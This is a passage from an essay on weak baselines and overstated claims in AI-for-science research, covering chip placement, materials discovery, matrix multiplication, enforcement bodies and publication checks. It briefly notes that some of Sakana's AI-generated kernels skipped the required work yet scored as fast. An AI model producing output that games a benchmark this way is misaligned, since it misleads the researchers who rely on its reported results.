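| Google's chip placement, 2021 | Weak annealing program, RePlAce near its defaults, private test blocks | Strongest method; release | Whether the agent's lead on Google's own blocks is real, as long as the blocks stay secret |
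| San Diego's first rerun, 2023 | Undertrained agent with too few collectors | Strongest method; budget | Whether 45 nm designs are a fair test of a method built for newer chips |
| Sakana's kernels | Some kernels skipped the work, and some baselines were slow | Validity; strongest method | Whether slow code that people really write is a fair baseline |
| AlphaEvolve as a search system | No comparison with simpler searches, and at first no list of failures | Budget; release | How much credit belongs to the people who set up each problem |

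The rules come from the same cases that the table tests them on, which partly explains their success. The last column, which shows what the rules miss, is more informative. Much of what they miss is a question of definition, such as what makes a compound new. No rule can settle that, but researchers can state their definition next to their count. Song and colleagues did this for GNoME, reporting a different share of known crystals for each of three definitions of a match.

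A team can also follow a rule and still get the wrong answer. MatterGen's developers searched the prior art, but their software failed to recognize the older oxide.

### Two rules from fluid dynamics

McGreivy and Hakim drew up two rules for their review of machine learning in fluid dynamics and applied them to claims from dozens of research groups. The first is to compare methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. The second is to compare with an efficient standard method, not one that specialists would consider slow for the equation being solved.

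An article on computer graphics compared its neural network with a standard solver at equal runtime and at equal accuracy. In the first comparison, the solver ran for 34 steps, which took as long as the network. In the second, it ran for 116 steps to match the network's accuracy, and the network was 4.1 times faster.

Of the 60 articles with weak baselines, at least 41 broke the rule on equal accuracy, 25 broke the rule on efficient methods, and at least six broke both. The more common fault takes less expertise to avoid, since anyone with a standard solver can run it on a coarser grid, while choosing the best solver for an equation takes experience. The two physicists passed an article whenever they were unsure, so their count is more likely to be too low than too high. Three of the 25 articles that used an inefficient method included a stronger baseline in the body or appendix but reported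 the weaker one in the abstract.

The review also shows why papers should have to report failures. McGreivy and Hakim sampled 60 articles on physics-informed neural networks, a popular technique that is much slower than standard solvers at this kind of problem. Only five mentioned speed relative to a standard solver in the abstract, and only seven mentioned it anywhere. By contrast, of the 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard solver, 61 put the comparison in the abstract. In a separate sample of 232 abstracts that reported results, 220 mentioned only positive results and none mentioned only negative ones.

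They advise authors to compare each new method with both standard solvers and other machine learning methods, and to explain in a separate paragraph how they chose the baselines and why the comparison is fair. Authors should also justify their choice of hardware, since a neural network gains more from a graphics processor than many standard solvers do. They should be wary of comparing a specialized network with a general-purpose package, which sacrifices speed to handle many equations.

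The 2026 review *Generative AI in Turbulence* recommends configuring baseline solvers for the problem being studied and reporting failures as well as successes. It attributes many weak baselines to authors from outside the field, who may not know which solver is best. *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (2026) says authors should count the computation needed to produce training data, train the network and run it, averaged over the number of times people will use it. It also lists four public benchmark suites, PDEBench, CFDBench, PINNacle and APEBench. Shared benchmarks save each team from building its own baseline, but they can also spread a weak one, as KernelBench did with its slow diagonal-matrix code. McGreivy and Hakim stopped searching in April 2023, so their 79% may not describe articles published since.

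### Comparing one search with another

AlphaEvolve's developers claimed both that they had built a good search method and that it had made discoveries, and *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* separates the two claims. They need different evidence, because a discovery can be valuable even if the method that found it is inefficient. Researchers who propose a search method should compare it with simple ones, using the same language models, expert advice and problem setup. Those who present a discovery should disclose the advice in their prompts and how they set up the search, so that others can tell where the result came from.

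A rule that every method gets the same budget must also say how to measure that budget. The study gave each method $20 per problem, but the two simple methods finished in one to three hours while ShinkaEvolve took about ten, because the simple methods can run many attempts at once and ShinkaEvolve builds each program on earlier ones. With a deadline instead of a spending limit, the simple methods would have looked even better. A fair report therefore gives the money spent, the time taken and the number of attempts.

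When scores vary between runs, a method with a higher average can still lose most comparisons. Gideoni and colleagues give the example of two programs that answer test questions. One always gets 20% right. The other gets 12% right nine times out of ten and 100% right the rest of the time, so its average is 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 100 = 20.8%. The second program has the higher average but loses nine comparisons in ten. They recommend reporting the probability that one method beats another in a single run, alongside a margin of error. Researchers can test every candidate on a few questions and retest only the top fifth on many more, which Gideoni and colleagues estimate costs half as much as testing every candidate thoroughly.

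### What a leading conference asks for

NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, requires a *Paper Checklist* with every paper. The first question is whether the main claims in the abstract and introduction accurately reflect the paper's contributions and scope. A strict reviewer could use it to object to an introduction that drops the words "in this setting." It would do little against a weak baseline, because "ten times faster than standard PyTorch" can accurately describe a misleading experiment.

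The NeurIPS (2026) handbook encourages authors to submit the code for training and evaluating their models. The code may depend on special hardware, or on commercial libraries that do not contain the paper's own algorithm. By that standard, Google could have left out Cadence's software but not the simulated annealing program it wrote itself. Authors must also describe any important or unusual use of a language model in their method, such as to guide a search.

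Under the NeurIPS (2026) guidelines, reviewers judge whether a paper's claims are well supported and its methods appropriate, but the general criteria don't cover the strength of baselines. For "use-inspired" papers, which address a practical need in another field, the guidelines call for comparing new methods with "any commonly used non-ML approaches" as well as with machine learning methods. This is close to the rule about the strongest method, but a commonly used method may not be a good one, and authors can avoid the requirement by submitting under "general" because they choose their own category.

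NeurIPS is more direct about competition proposals, and tells reviewers to ask, "Are baselines available and credible?" Reviewers should also check for safeguards against gaming the score, and for rules, such as limits on computing, that give less wealthy groups a fair chance. The same questions would suit ordinary papers that claim to beat a rival.

The *REFORMS* standards go further than the general NeurIPS criteria because they cover how authors tuned the baselines, but none of these documents calls for an advocate of the baseline to do the tuning.

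### Comparisons fixed in advance

Researchers can avoid some of these arguments by deciding what counts as a win before anyone has a result. Epoch AI does this on its page about multiplying 4×4 matrices, where the target is a scheme with 47 or fewer multiplications over the complex numbers. It lists 48 as the current best and explains that AlphaTensor's 47 works only modulo 2.

A solver submits a file that lists the coefficients for each multiplication, with those for the first matrix kept separate from those for the second. This format excludes Winograd's trick of adding entries of one matrix to entries of the other. The check uses ordinary arithmetic, so AlphaTensor's scheme would fail it.

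The coefficients must also be exact. Epoch AI rejects decimals, so even 0.5 has to be written as 1/2. For complex numbers, the solver supplies a polynomial and writes each coefficient in terms of one of its roots, *t*. With the polynomial *t*² + 1, for example, *t* is *i*, and the coefficient (1 + *i*)/2 becomes the pair 1/2, 1/2. A numerical solution like Kaporin's would not qualify until someone converted it to exact form. So before anyone submits a solution, the rules either exclude each rival result that caused confusion in 2025 or specify exactly where it stands.

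The page sets no limit on the computing budget, but it includes a warning that somebody might solve the problem with more computing power and learn nothing about the mathematics. A scheme with 47 multiplications would be an undisputed record, but people could still argue about how much credit the search method deserved.

Chip design problems have no exact answer, so a benchmark has to combine a pass-or-fail test with a measurement of quality. *IC-Atlas* (Wong, 2026) describes 24 digital and 9 analog design tasks in which an AI agent receives a specification and has to produce a finished physical layout. Independent programs first check that the circuit works and obeys the physical rules, then measure timing and power on the completed layout instead of using a proxy such as estimated wire length. A design earns credit for its quality relative to a baseline only if it passes the checks.

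Six agents made 396 attempts, and 25.0% of the final digital designs and 35.2% of the analog ones were valid. Each agent probably tried each task twice, which would mean 72 of 288 digital designs and 38 of 108 analog designs were valid. Nearly three quarters of the attempts therefore failed to produce a valid design. If the benchmark had measured gains without checking validity, some of the invalid designs might have scored well, as Sakana's broken kernels did.

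IC-Atlas also scores how efficiently an agent improves its design. It plots the best valid quality so far against the computing used, takes the area under the curve, and reduces it according to how many of the agent's saved versions failed the checks. Suppose two agents have no valid design until they reach a quality of 1, one after a fifth of the computing and the other after four fifths. The areas are 0.8 and 0.2. If half of the faster agent's saved versions failed and the penalty is a simple multiplication, its score falls to 0.4.

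A score relative to a baseline means little if the baseline is weak. *ChiProgramBench* (2026), which asks agents to reconstruct circuits by experimenting on them, uses optimized open-source designs as baselines. Each change to a design was kept only if it reduced the product of power, area and delay and the circuit's outputs still matched those of the previous version. An agent that beats one of these baselines has therefore beaten a design that someone tried to improve, which Sakana could not claim for its diagonal-matrix kernel.

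McGreivy and Hakim suggest two other ways to fix a comparison early. In a registered report, referees review the plan before the experiments, and the journal promises to publish the results whether or not the new method wins. In a challenge problem, a field agrees on a task that is unsolved or very tedious, has a checkable answer and would be valuable to solve. They base this idea on CASP, a contest held every two years in which teams predict the shapes of proteins. The 4×4 matrix problem clearly meets the first two conditions, but its value is less certain, since Epoch AI itself rates the problem only "moderately interesting."

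### When the strongest method is costly, disputed or secret

A strong baseline can take less computing than a weak one. In nine of the ten fluid dynamics comparisons that McGreivy and Hakim reran, the stronger baseline was at least 100 times faster than the weaker one, and they ran some of them on a laptop. Knowing which method to use is harder, and they advise authors to ask or collaborate with specialists. In chip placement, the comparison itself took a lot of computing, since Google's agent ran for up to 189 hours per design in the second San Diego rerun. A team that can't run a comparison like that can still report a narrower result, such as a speedup over the default software.

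Specialists may also disagree about which method is strongest. According to McGreivy and Hakim, even researchers with years of experience find it hard to predict which solver will be fastest for a given equation. They gave eight articles a warning instead of a verdict on this point because they could not be sure. They recommend testing several methods, using the fastest as the baseline and admitting any remaining doubt. When the disagreement is about fairness, as with PyTorch's TF32 setting, authors can publish the speedup over each baseline, as Amazon's team did for its kernels, so that readers can judge for themselves.

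Secrecy is harder to deal with, because companies have legitimate reasons to protect chip designs and software licences have forbidden published comparisons. One answer is for a third party to hold the secret material. *ICLayout-Bench* (2026) contains 165 circuit-layout tasks, some public and some private, and covers both open-source and commercial design software. An independent evaluator reruns the checks on each frozen submission before scoring it. The tasks span manufacturing processes from 3 to 180 nanometres, which makes it harder to dismiss the results as relevant only to old chips, as Google's researchers did with the San Diego tests.

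Where no third party has access, the claim can still be trustworthy if it is limited to what the company measured, such as "23% faster than the kernel Google was using."

### Young methods

A strict comparison could also discourage a method that needs time to mature. McGreivy reports in *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype* that, after the fluid dynamics review, Johannes Brandstetter of Johannes Kepler University Linz argued that AI might do better on more complex industrial problems and called the field's future "undeniably promising." Brandstetter co-founded a company that sells AI simulations.

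The worry about discouraging young methods is reasonable, because a test can be too strict. *Large language model agents for dispersion engineering of visible achromatic metalenses* (2026) carefully compares ways to design flat lenses. Every method gets 160 proposals and the same checks, and in each run the language model has to beat the best of four rivals that do not use one. Winning all five runs gives a P value of 1/32, or (1/2)⁵, the smallest the test can produce, so a single loss is enough to fail. A language model that beats the best rival in 80% of runs would win all five only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so failing the test is weak evidence that a method is bad. More runs would make the test fairer without weakening the baseline.

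McGreivy and Hakim write that journals should not reject an article for failing to beat a baseline, only for making a poor comparison. NeurIPS has a category called "Concept & Feasibility" for highly original ideas whose promise goes beyond what one paper can test, and another for negative results. Both set a high bar for originality, so they will not take every unfinished method, but they let authors publish a promising idea without exaggerating its speed.

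Weak comparisons can harm a young field too. McGreivy began using physics-informed neural networks in 2019 but could not get them to work on equations slightly harder than those in the original paper, and a friend at another university had also failed. Four years passed before anyone published a paper on how the technique fails. The original paper has been cited 14,000 times. Stephan Hoyer's team at Google Research also found that AI's advantage on fluid equations was smaller in comparisons with better solvers. Hoyer moved on to weather and climate, where AI forecasts have been up to 20% more accurate than traditional ones.

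## Who catches weak baselines, and who should enforce the rules?

Outsiders, usually specialists or users who happened to look, have caught most of the weak baselines so far, often quickly. Formal corrections took much longer, if they came at all.

| Claim | First public objection | Formal correction | Time from claim to correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI CUDA Engineer, February 2025: kernels 10 to 100 times faster | Users who timed the kernels, within days | Sakana's apology, then a revised paper later in 2025 | Days for the apology, months for the paper |
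| AlphaEvolve, May 2025: first improvement on 49 multiplications in 56 years | Readers who cited Winograd's 1968 method, soon afterwards | None known, but a footnote covered the older methods by 16 May | No correction |
| A-Lab, November 2023: 41 novel compounds | Robert Palgrave on X, within weeks | Author correction, 2026 | At least 25 months |
| MatterGen, January 2025: a new tantalum-chromium oxide | Juelsholt's critique, dated 2026 | None known | No correction |
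| Google's chip placement, June 2021: layouts at least as good as human ones | Press reports of a dispute inside Google, May 2022 | Addendum, September 2024, which let the claims stand | 39 months |

People found Sakana's error fastest because the company had published its kernels and anyone with the right processor could time one in minutes. AlphaEvolve's scheme was just as easy to check, and specialists knew Winograd's method well. Kaporin's 48-multiplication scheme from 2024 was harder to find, and the complaints reported in the news did not mention it.

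Checking the two materials claims required a chemist who knew the right family of compounds. The first people to dispute the chip-placement claim were Google employees, because checking it required access to Google's private designs.

How quickly someone objects depends mostly on how much the claimant has released. After that, whoever controls the record determines how quickly it changes. Sakana could rewrite its own web page, whereas the A-Lab team, *Nature*'s editors and new reviewers all had to agree on a correction.

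### What an enforcer needs

To enforce rules about baselines, a body needs to know the field, see the evidence, have no stake in the outcome and be able to impose a penalty, but none of the candidates meets all four requirements.

| Candidate | Expertise | Access to private evidence | Independence | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journals | Borrowed from reviewers | Only what authors supply | Partial, because they are judging their own decisions | Warning, correction or retraction |
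| Conferences and contests | Good | Contests have their own hidden tests | Usually good | Rejection or disqualification |
| Keepers of catalogues | Very good in a narrow area | Rarely needed | Good | Leaving a result off the list |
| Companies | Very good | Full | Poor | Withholding a paper |
| Independent evaluators | Good in AI, uneven elsewhere | By agreement | Depends on who pays | Publishing the result |
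| Funders | Borrowed from panels | Whatever the grant requires | Good | Withholding money |
| Regulators and courts | Poor | Can compel it | Good | Fines and court orders |

### How *Nature* handled the chip-placement paper

Andrew Kahng, the senior researcher behind RePlAce, was an unusually well-qualified reviewer for Google's *Nature* paper on macro placement. *Communications of the ACM* reported that he began reviewing it in November 2020 and later identified himself as Reviewer #3. Markov (2024) writes in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* that Reviewer #3 asked for the public tests that the paper left out.

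Kahng nevertheless wrote the commentary that *Nature* published with the paper. He said the results "can indeed seem magical" to people who had long worked on chip design, and he expected the industry to try to replicate them.

According to Markov, the editors had also made acceptance conditional on the release of code and data. *Nature* generally requires authors to make both available promptly. Google released its code seven months after publication, and in March 2022 the authors added a link to it in a correction, as The Register's *Google's claims of super-human AI chip layout back under the microscope* reported. The simulated annealing program and the TPU blocks were still missing.

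Kahng's group presented its first rerun in March 2023. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University and a former editor-in-chief of *Communications of the ACM*, told the magazine that he would not have published the Google paper and that *Nature*'s editors should explain their decision or retract it. Kahng declined to make that judgement.

On 20 September 2023, *Nature* added a note warning that critics had questioned the performance claims and that the editors were investigating. It withdrew Kahng's commentary the next day. The reason given in the retraction notice was that he had changed his assessment, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023). By then, other papers had cited Google's paper well over 100 times.

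*Nature* also began a second round of peer review. In April 2024 Karl Ziemelis, its chief physical sciences editor, told the authors that they should publish an addendum instead of a correction because there was "little that actually needs correcting," according to a private message quoted by Goldie and colleagues. The addendum appeared in September 2024, and *Nature* removed the warning.

Markov replied that the addendum addressed none of the major concerns. The addendum's main new evidence was the test, on one TPU block, of whether the rough initial layout had mattered. A reader of Communications of the ACM pointed out that this block had far less wiring than the ones in the original paper and was only about 24% full, so a bad layout would have been hard to produce.

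The process was too slow, whether the critics or Google's researchers were right. *Nature* took 27 months to warn readers, then left the warning on the paper for a year, including five months after the editors had decided that little needed correcting. It could have added a short note much earlier stating the undisputed facts that the test designs were private and that the authors had not released the annealing program.

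The A-Lab case went better, partly because outside reviewers could examine the X-ray patterns used as evidence. In their *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that their claims of novelty "were subject to misinterpretation." They reanalysed the patterns by hand, and new reviewers checked the work. Four of the 40 reported successes proved inconclusive.

Szymanski and colleagues also dropped another compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because they had included it in the training data by mistake. It therefore did not fit their explanation that the targets were new to the prediction platform. The correction does not answer the critics' main finding, that A-Lab made nothing new to science, but the paper no longer claims that A-Lab did.

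### The dispute inside Google

Satrajit Chatterjee, a senior engineering manager at Google, evaluated the chip-placement project as part of his job, according to Bloomberg's *Fired Google AI Engineer’s Whistleblower Lawsuit Moves Ahead* (2023). He was one of the researchers behind the internal draft that found improved simulated annealing usually beat Google's agent. In February 2022 a Google committee declined to let the team publish it. Google fired Chatterjee in March, and he sued on 6 May.

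In his *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (2023), which he swore was true, Chatterjee accuses Google of making fraudulent statements about its method and firing him for objecting. He also alleges that Google used the research to help win a cloud-computing deal, reportedly worth $120 million, with a firm that the documents call "Company S." People familiar with the matter told The Register that this was Synopsys, which sells chip-design software and also employs Markov. Chatterjee had written to Google's chief executive that "it would have been unethical to imply that we had revolutionary technology" when the tests showed otherwise.

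Google says it had good cause to fire him. Colleagues accused him of going too far in his criticism, for example by calling the work a "train wreck" and a "tire fire." The company investigated his conduct, and he denies wrongdoing.

According to a sworn statement from the case that Goldie and colleagues cite, Chatterjee told a Google investigator that he suspected fraud but had no evidence of it. They cite a second sworn statement for the committee's verdict against the draft. They say they also gave the committee short scripts with which the agent beat the draft's improved annealing program.

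In July 2023 Judge Frederick Chung tentatively refused to dismiss the case, finding that Chatterjee had adequately supported his claim that Google fired him for refusing to take part in something unlawful (The Star, *Fired Google AI engineer's whistleblower lawsuit moves ahead*, 2023). At that stage a judge asks whether the allegations would justify a lawsuit if they were true, so the ruling isn't evidence of fraud.

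The two accounts differ mostly over motives, which a court may be able to settle. Neither is good evidence about whether the baseline was strong. The San Diego reruns are better evidence, and they support the draft's main finding on public designs. Fraud isn't needed to explain that result, because researchers can honestly believe that a weak rival program is good enough.

Chatterjee had the access that outside critics lacked, but he worked for the company whose claim he was testing. Internal evaluators need the right to publish unfavourable results, or at least to send them to the journal considering the paper. *Nature* was reviewing Google's paper while people inside the company were disputing it, and the journal's reviewers would have benefited from seeing both sides.

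### Licences that forbid published tests

Conferences and contest organizers can ask authors to compare an AI method with the best commercial software, but the authors may not be legally allowed to publish the results.

Software licences in the chip-design industry normally forbid benchmarking, reverse engineering and the disclosure of commands and reports. Kahng (2022) reports in *A Mixed Open-Source and Proprietary EDA Commons for Education and Prototyping* that the same terms bind students and professors who use the software through university programmes. Universities can afford the software, since one might pay about $3,000 for 300 licences to everything a supplier sells. One Synopsys licence prohibits customers from giving benchmark results to third parties, even if they ran the tests without the company's help.

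Kahng considers such terms reasonable for companies to impose. A supplier has good reason to fear that a rival will run its program badly and publish the result, as the dispute over Google's agent shows. But the ban also protects suppliers from fair tests and gives authors an excuse to leave out the strongest baseline. The ban can also hide results that would help an AI company, such as the details of Google's blind test in 2020.

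Cadence and Synopsys have relaxed their policies on sharing scripts since late 2022, which allowed Cheng and colleagues to publish their scripts for Cadence's tools. Neither company would give Communications of the ACM an explanation in 2023, so other researchers are unsure what they may publish.

Free software solves only part of the problem. The US defence research agency DARPA has funded OpenROAD, the open-source project that now includes RePlAce, and anyone can publish a comparison with it. But Kahng writes that only commercial tools approved by chip factories can correctly handle designs for the newest manufacturing processes. The free baseline is therefore weakest for the newest chips, which Google says matter most.

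Conference organizers could negotiate a standing exception with the suppliers that lets authors publish results for a commercial tool, provided the supplier has first had a few weeks to suggest better settings. If a licence still prevented a comparison, the authors would have to say so in the paper. Markov suggests that such authors compare their method with academic software and accept that a small improvement over it is not compelling.

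Contests avoid weak baselines because suppliers can enter their own programs, but organizers can't make a company take part, and Google stayed out of the 2023 contest on macro placement.

### The curator of the Erdős problems

In October 2025, Kevin Weil of OpenAI credited GPT-5 with solving ten Erdős problems that Thomas Bloom's website listed as open. Bloom has no formal power over AI companies, but within days he corrected the claim on X, explaining that "open" on his site meant only that he personally did not know of a paper with a solution. GPT-5 had found papers he had missed. Weil deleted his post.

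Bloom could act quickly because he knew exactly what the baseline was. It was his own knowledge of a large and scattered literature, which OpenAI had treated as the knowledge of the whole field. He needed no private data or editor's approval. The only penalty he could impose was embarrassment, which was enough because journalists and rival companies were paying attention.

The episode also shows that a catalogue can mislead readers by calling a problem "open." Curators could reduce the risk by replacing that word with a dated statement of what they had searched, such as "no solution found in a search of the literature in October 2025." Materials databases can mislead in the same way, since a compound is often missing only because nobody has entered it.

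Most catalogues depend on a few enthusiasts, whose work matters more as AI companies use the lists to choose problems and count successes. A company that relies on a catalogue should help pay for it and ask its keeper to check any claimed success before announcing it, which would probably have taken only one email in Weil's case.

### Companies checking themselves

Companies have the best expertise and access, and they can stop a bad claim before it becomes public. Sakana's apology shows that a company can also correct itself quickly when outsiders have clear evidence. Google arranged for a second team to reproduce its chip-placement results before releasing the code. This tested whether the method worked as described, but not whether the rival methods had been run well.

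Outsiders have little influence when a company disagrees with them. Communications of the ACM asked Google and Google DeepMind in 2024 for benchmark results for AlphaChip and did not get them. The magazine had reported in 2023 that some specialists would not speak openly about the dispute because Google gives so many research resources to academic computer scientists. Patrick Madden, who did criticize the paper, told the magazine, "I do not want to be in a fight with Google."

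The critics also had interests at stake. Kahng had developed one of the baselines, reviewed the paper and led the rerun. Markov discloses in a preprint that he works for Synopsys and that Kahng supervised his doctorate. Goldie and colleagues object that his later article left out his job and presented the internal Google draft as a separate evaluation without mentioning that he had co-written it. In a small field, the people who understand a baseline best have often built it. Excluding them would remove most of the expertise, so it is better to disclose their interests and let both sides tune their own methods.

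### Evaluators, funders and regulators

Independent evaluators are the best choice when the evidence has to stay private, as with Google's TPU blocks. METR and Epoch AI already examine AI systems and benchmarks, but neither specializes in chip design or crystallography, so they would have to hire people who do. They also depend on companies for access, so an evaluator should agree in advance that it will publish the result whether or not the company likes it.

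Funders can't do much about claims from company-funded research, which include most of those in the table. They have more influence over universities, where they could require grant holders to budget for a strong baseline and release their code. They could also pay for reruns, which are expensive and bring researchers little credit. Kahng's group worked on its first reconstruction of Google's method for about a year, according to Communications of the ACM.

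Kahng proposes a shared national service that would give researchers cloud access to commercial chip-design software. If funders built one, their contracts could require suppliers to let researchers publish benchmark results. This would be a more practical use of public money than asking grant panels to judge individual baselines.

Regulators can compel companies to hand over evidence, but they rarely know whether a baseline was strong. They are more likely to act when a company misleads customers or investors. In 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for a combined $400,000 over false statements about their use of AI. Deciding whether a firm used AI at all is much easier than deciding whether it tuned a rival program properly. Of these disputes, Chatterjee's allegation about the cloud deal is the closest to a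 regulator's normal work, because it is about what Google told a customer.

### Checks before publication or challenges afterwards

People who want stricter checks before publication say that corrections come too late. Vardi argues that an extraordinary claim needs its evidence when it is published, and Kahng's group has called for a culture of publishing "papers with code." The chip-placement case supports them on timing. *Nature* finished its inquiry three years after the paper came out, and by then Google had promoted the paper widely.

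One argument against relying on these checks is that reviewers can miss decisive facts. Even Kahng, who was as well placed as anyone to judge the paper, didn't learn during the review that Google had used commercial software to make a rough initial layout, according to The Register. Reviewers usually have a few weeks and no chance to rerun an experiment. Strict requirements could also keep out useful work. Susan Latturner, a chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World that A-Lab's approach was "worthy of high-level publication" even though she agreed with the criticism of its compounds.

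Open challenge works well when anyone can test the claim, as with Sakana's kernels, but badly when the evidence is private or the two sides don't cooperate. Markov writes that Google engineers reviewed the San Diego study before publication and raised no objections. Goldie and colleagues write that the engineers had objected, in writing and in meetings, to the small amount of computing power and the untuned proxy cost. They add that the paper's lead authors only learned of the study after it came out. A published exchange between the two groups would have settled what each had said, and might have prevented the undertuned first rerun.

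Critics also have to test code that keeps changing. The versions of Google's code that Cheng and colleagues used in their two studies were two and a half years apart, and Google changed several default training settings in between. If critics test an old version, supporters of the method can reasonably object that it is out of date, and critics can reasonably reply that the claim was about that version. Authors should therefore archive the exact code and settings behind each published result.

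Editorial checks and open challenges suit different faults. Before publication, editors can check whether a paper states the setting and date of the record, whether outsiders can obtain the rival programs, and whether the authors ran the tests that reviewers asked for or narrowed the claim instead. These checks take hours. Finding an obscure earlier compound or a better setting for a rival program can take months, so that work is better left to open challenge, provided the journal has a deadline for responding. An editor could post a neutral note within 60 days of a documented complaint and decide within a year.

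### Seven hundred manuscripts at once

Neither approach copes well with the volume of results AI systems now produce. In late November 2026, OpenAI's public repository of mathematics held 730 manuscripts in 375 series, including one that puts the matrix multiplication exponent at exactly 9/4, according to the Chinese news report *矩阵乘法难题被AI破解？* (凤凰网, 2026). An unreleased model wrote most of them after OpenAI gave it about 4,000 research questions. The results OpenAI selected took an average of about three hours each of computing at the level of ChatGPT Pro.

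Lean has checked about 42% of the main results, but someone still has to find out whether they are new. If searching the literature took two working days per series, one specialist would need 750 working days, or more than three years, to cover the whole repository. The work is hard to divide because the problems come from many branches of mathematics, and only a few people in each branch know its older papers.

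OpenAI describes the manuscripts as "raw research data" instead of finished papers. This is a fair warning, and it claims less than a journal article would. But it also shifts the checking from OpenAI to whoever wants to use a result, and no editor reviews the manuscripts before they become public. If OpenAI later cites one of them as a discovery, it should have to meet the same standard as anyone else, including a prior art search.

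Specialists could also check a random sample of the 375 series. Suppose they examined 50, which would take 100 working days, and found the main results of five in earlier papers. The estimate for the whole repository would be 10%, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Readers would then know roughly how far to trust a manuscript that nobody had examined, and specialists could save their fullest searches for the results that people wanted to build on. OpenAI could pay for the work, as long as somebody else chose the sample and the specialists.
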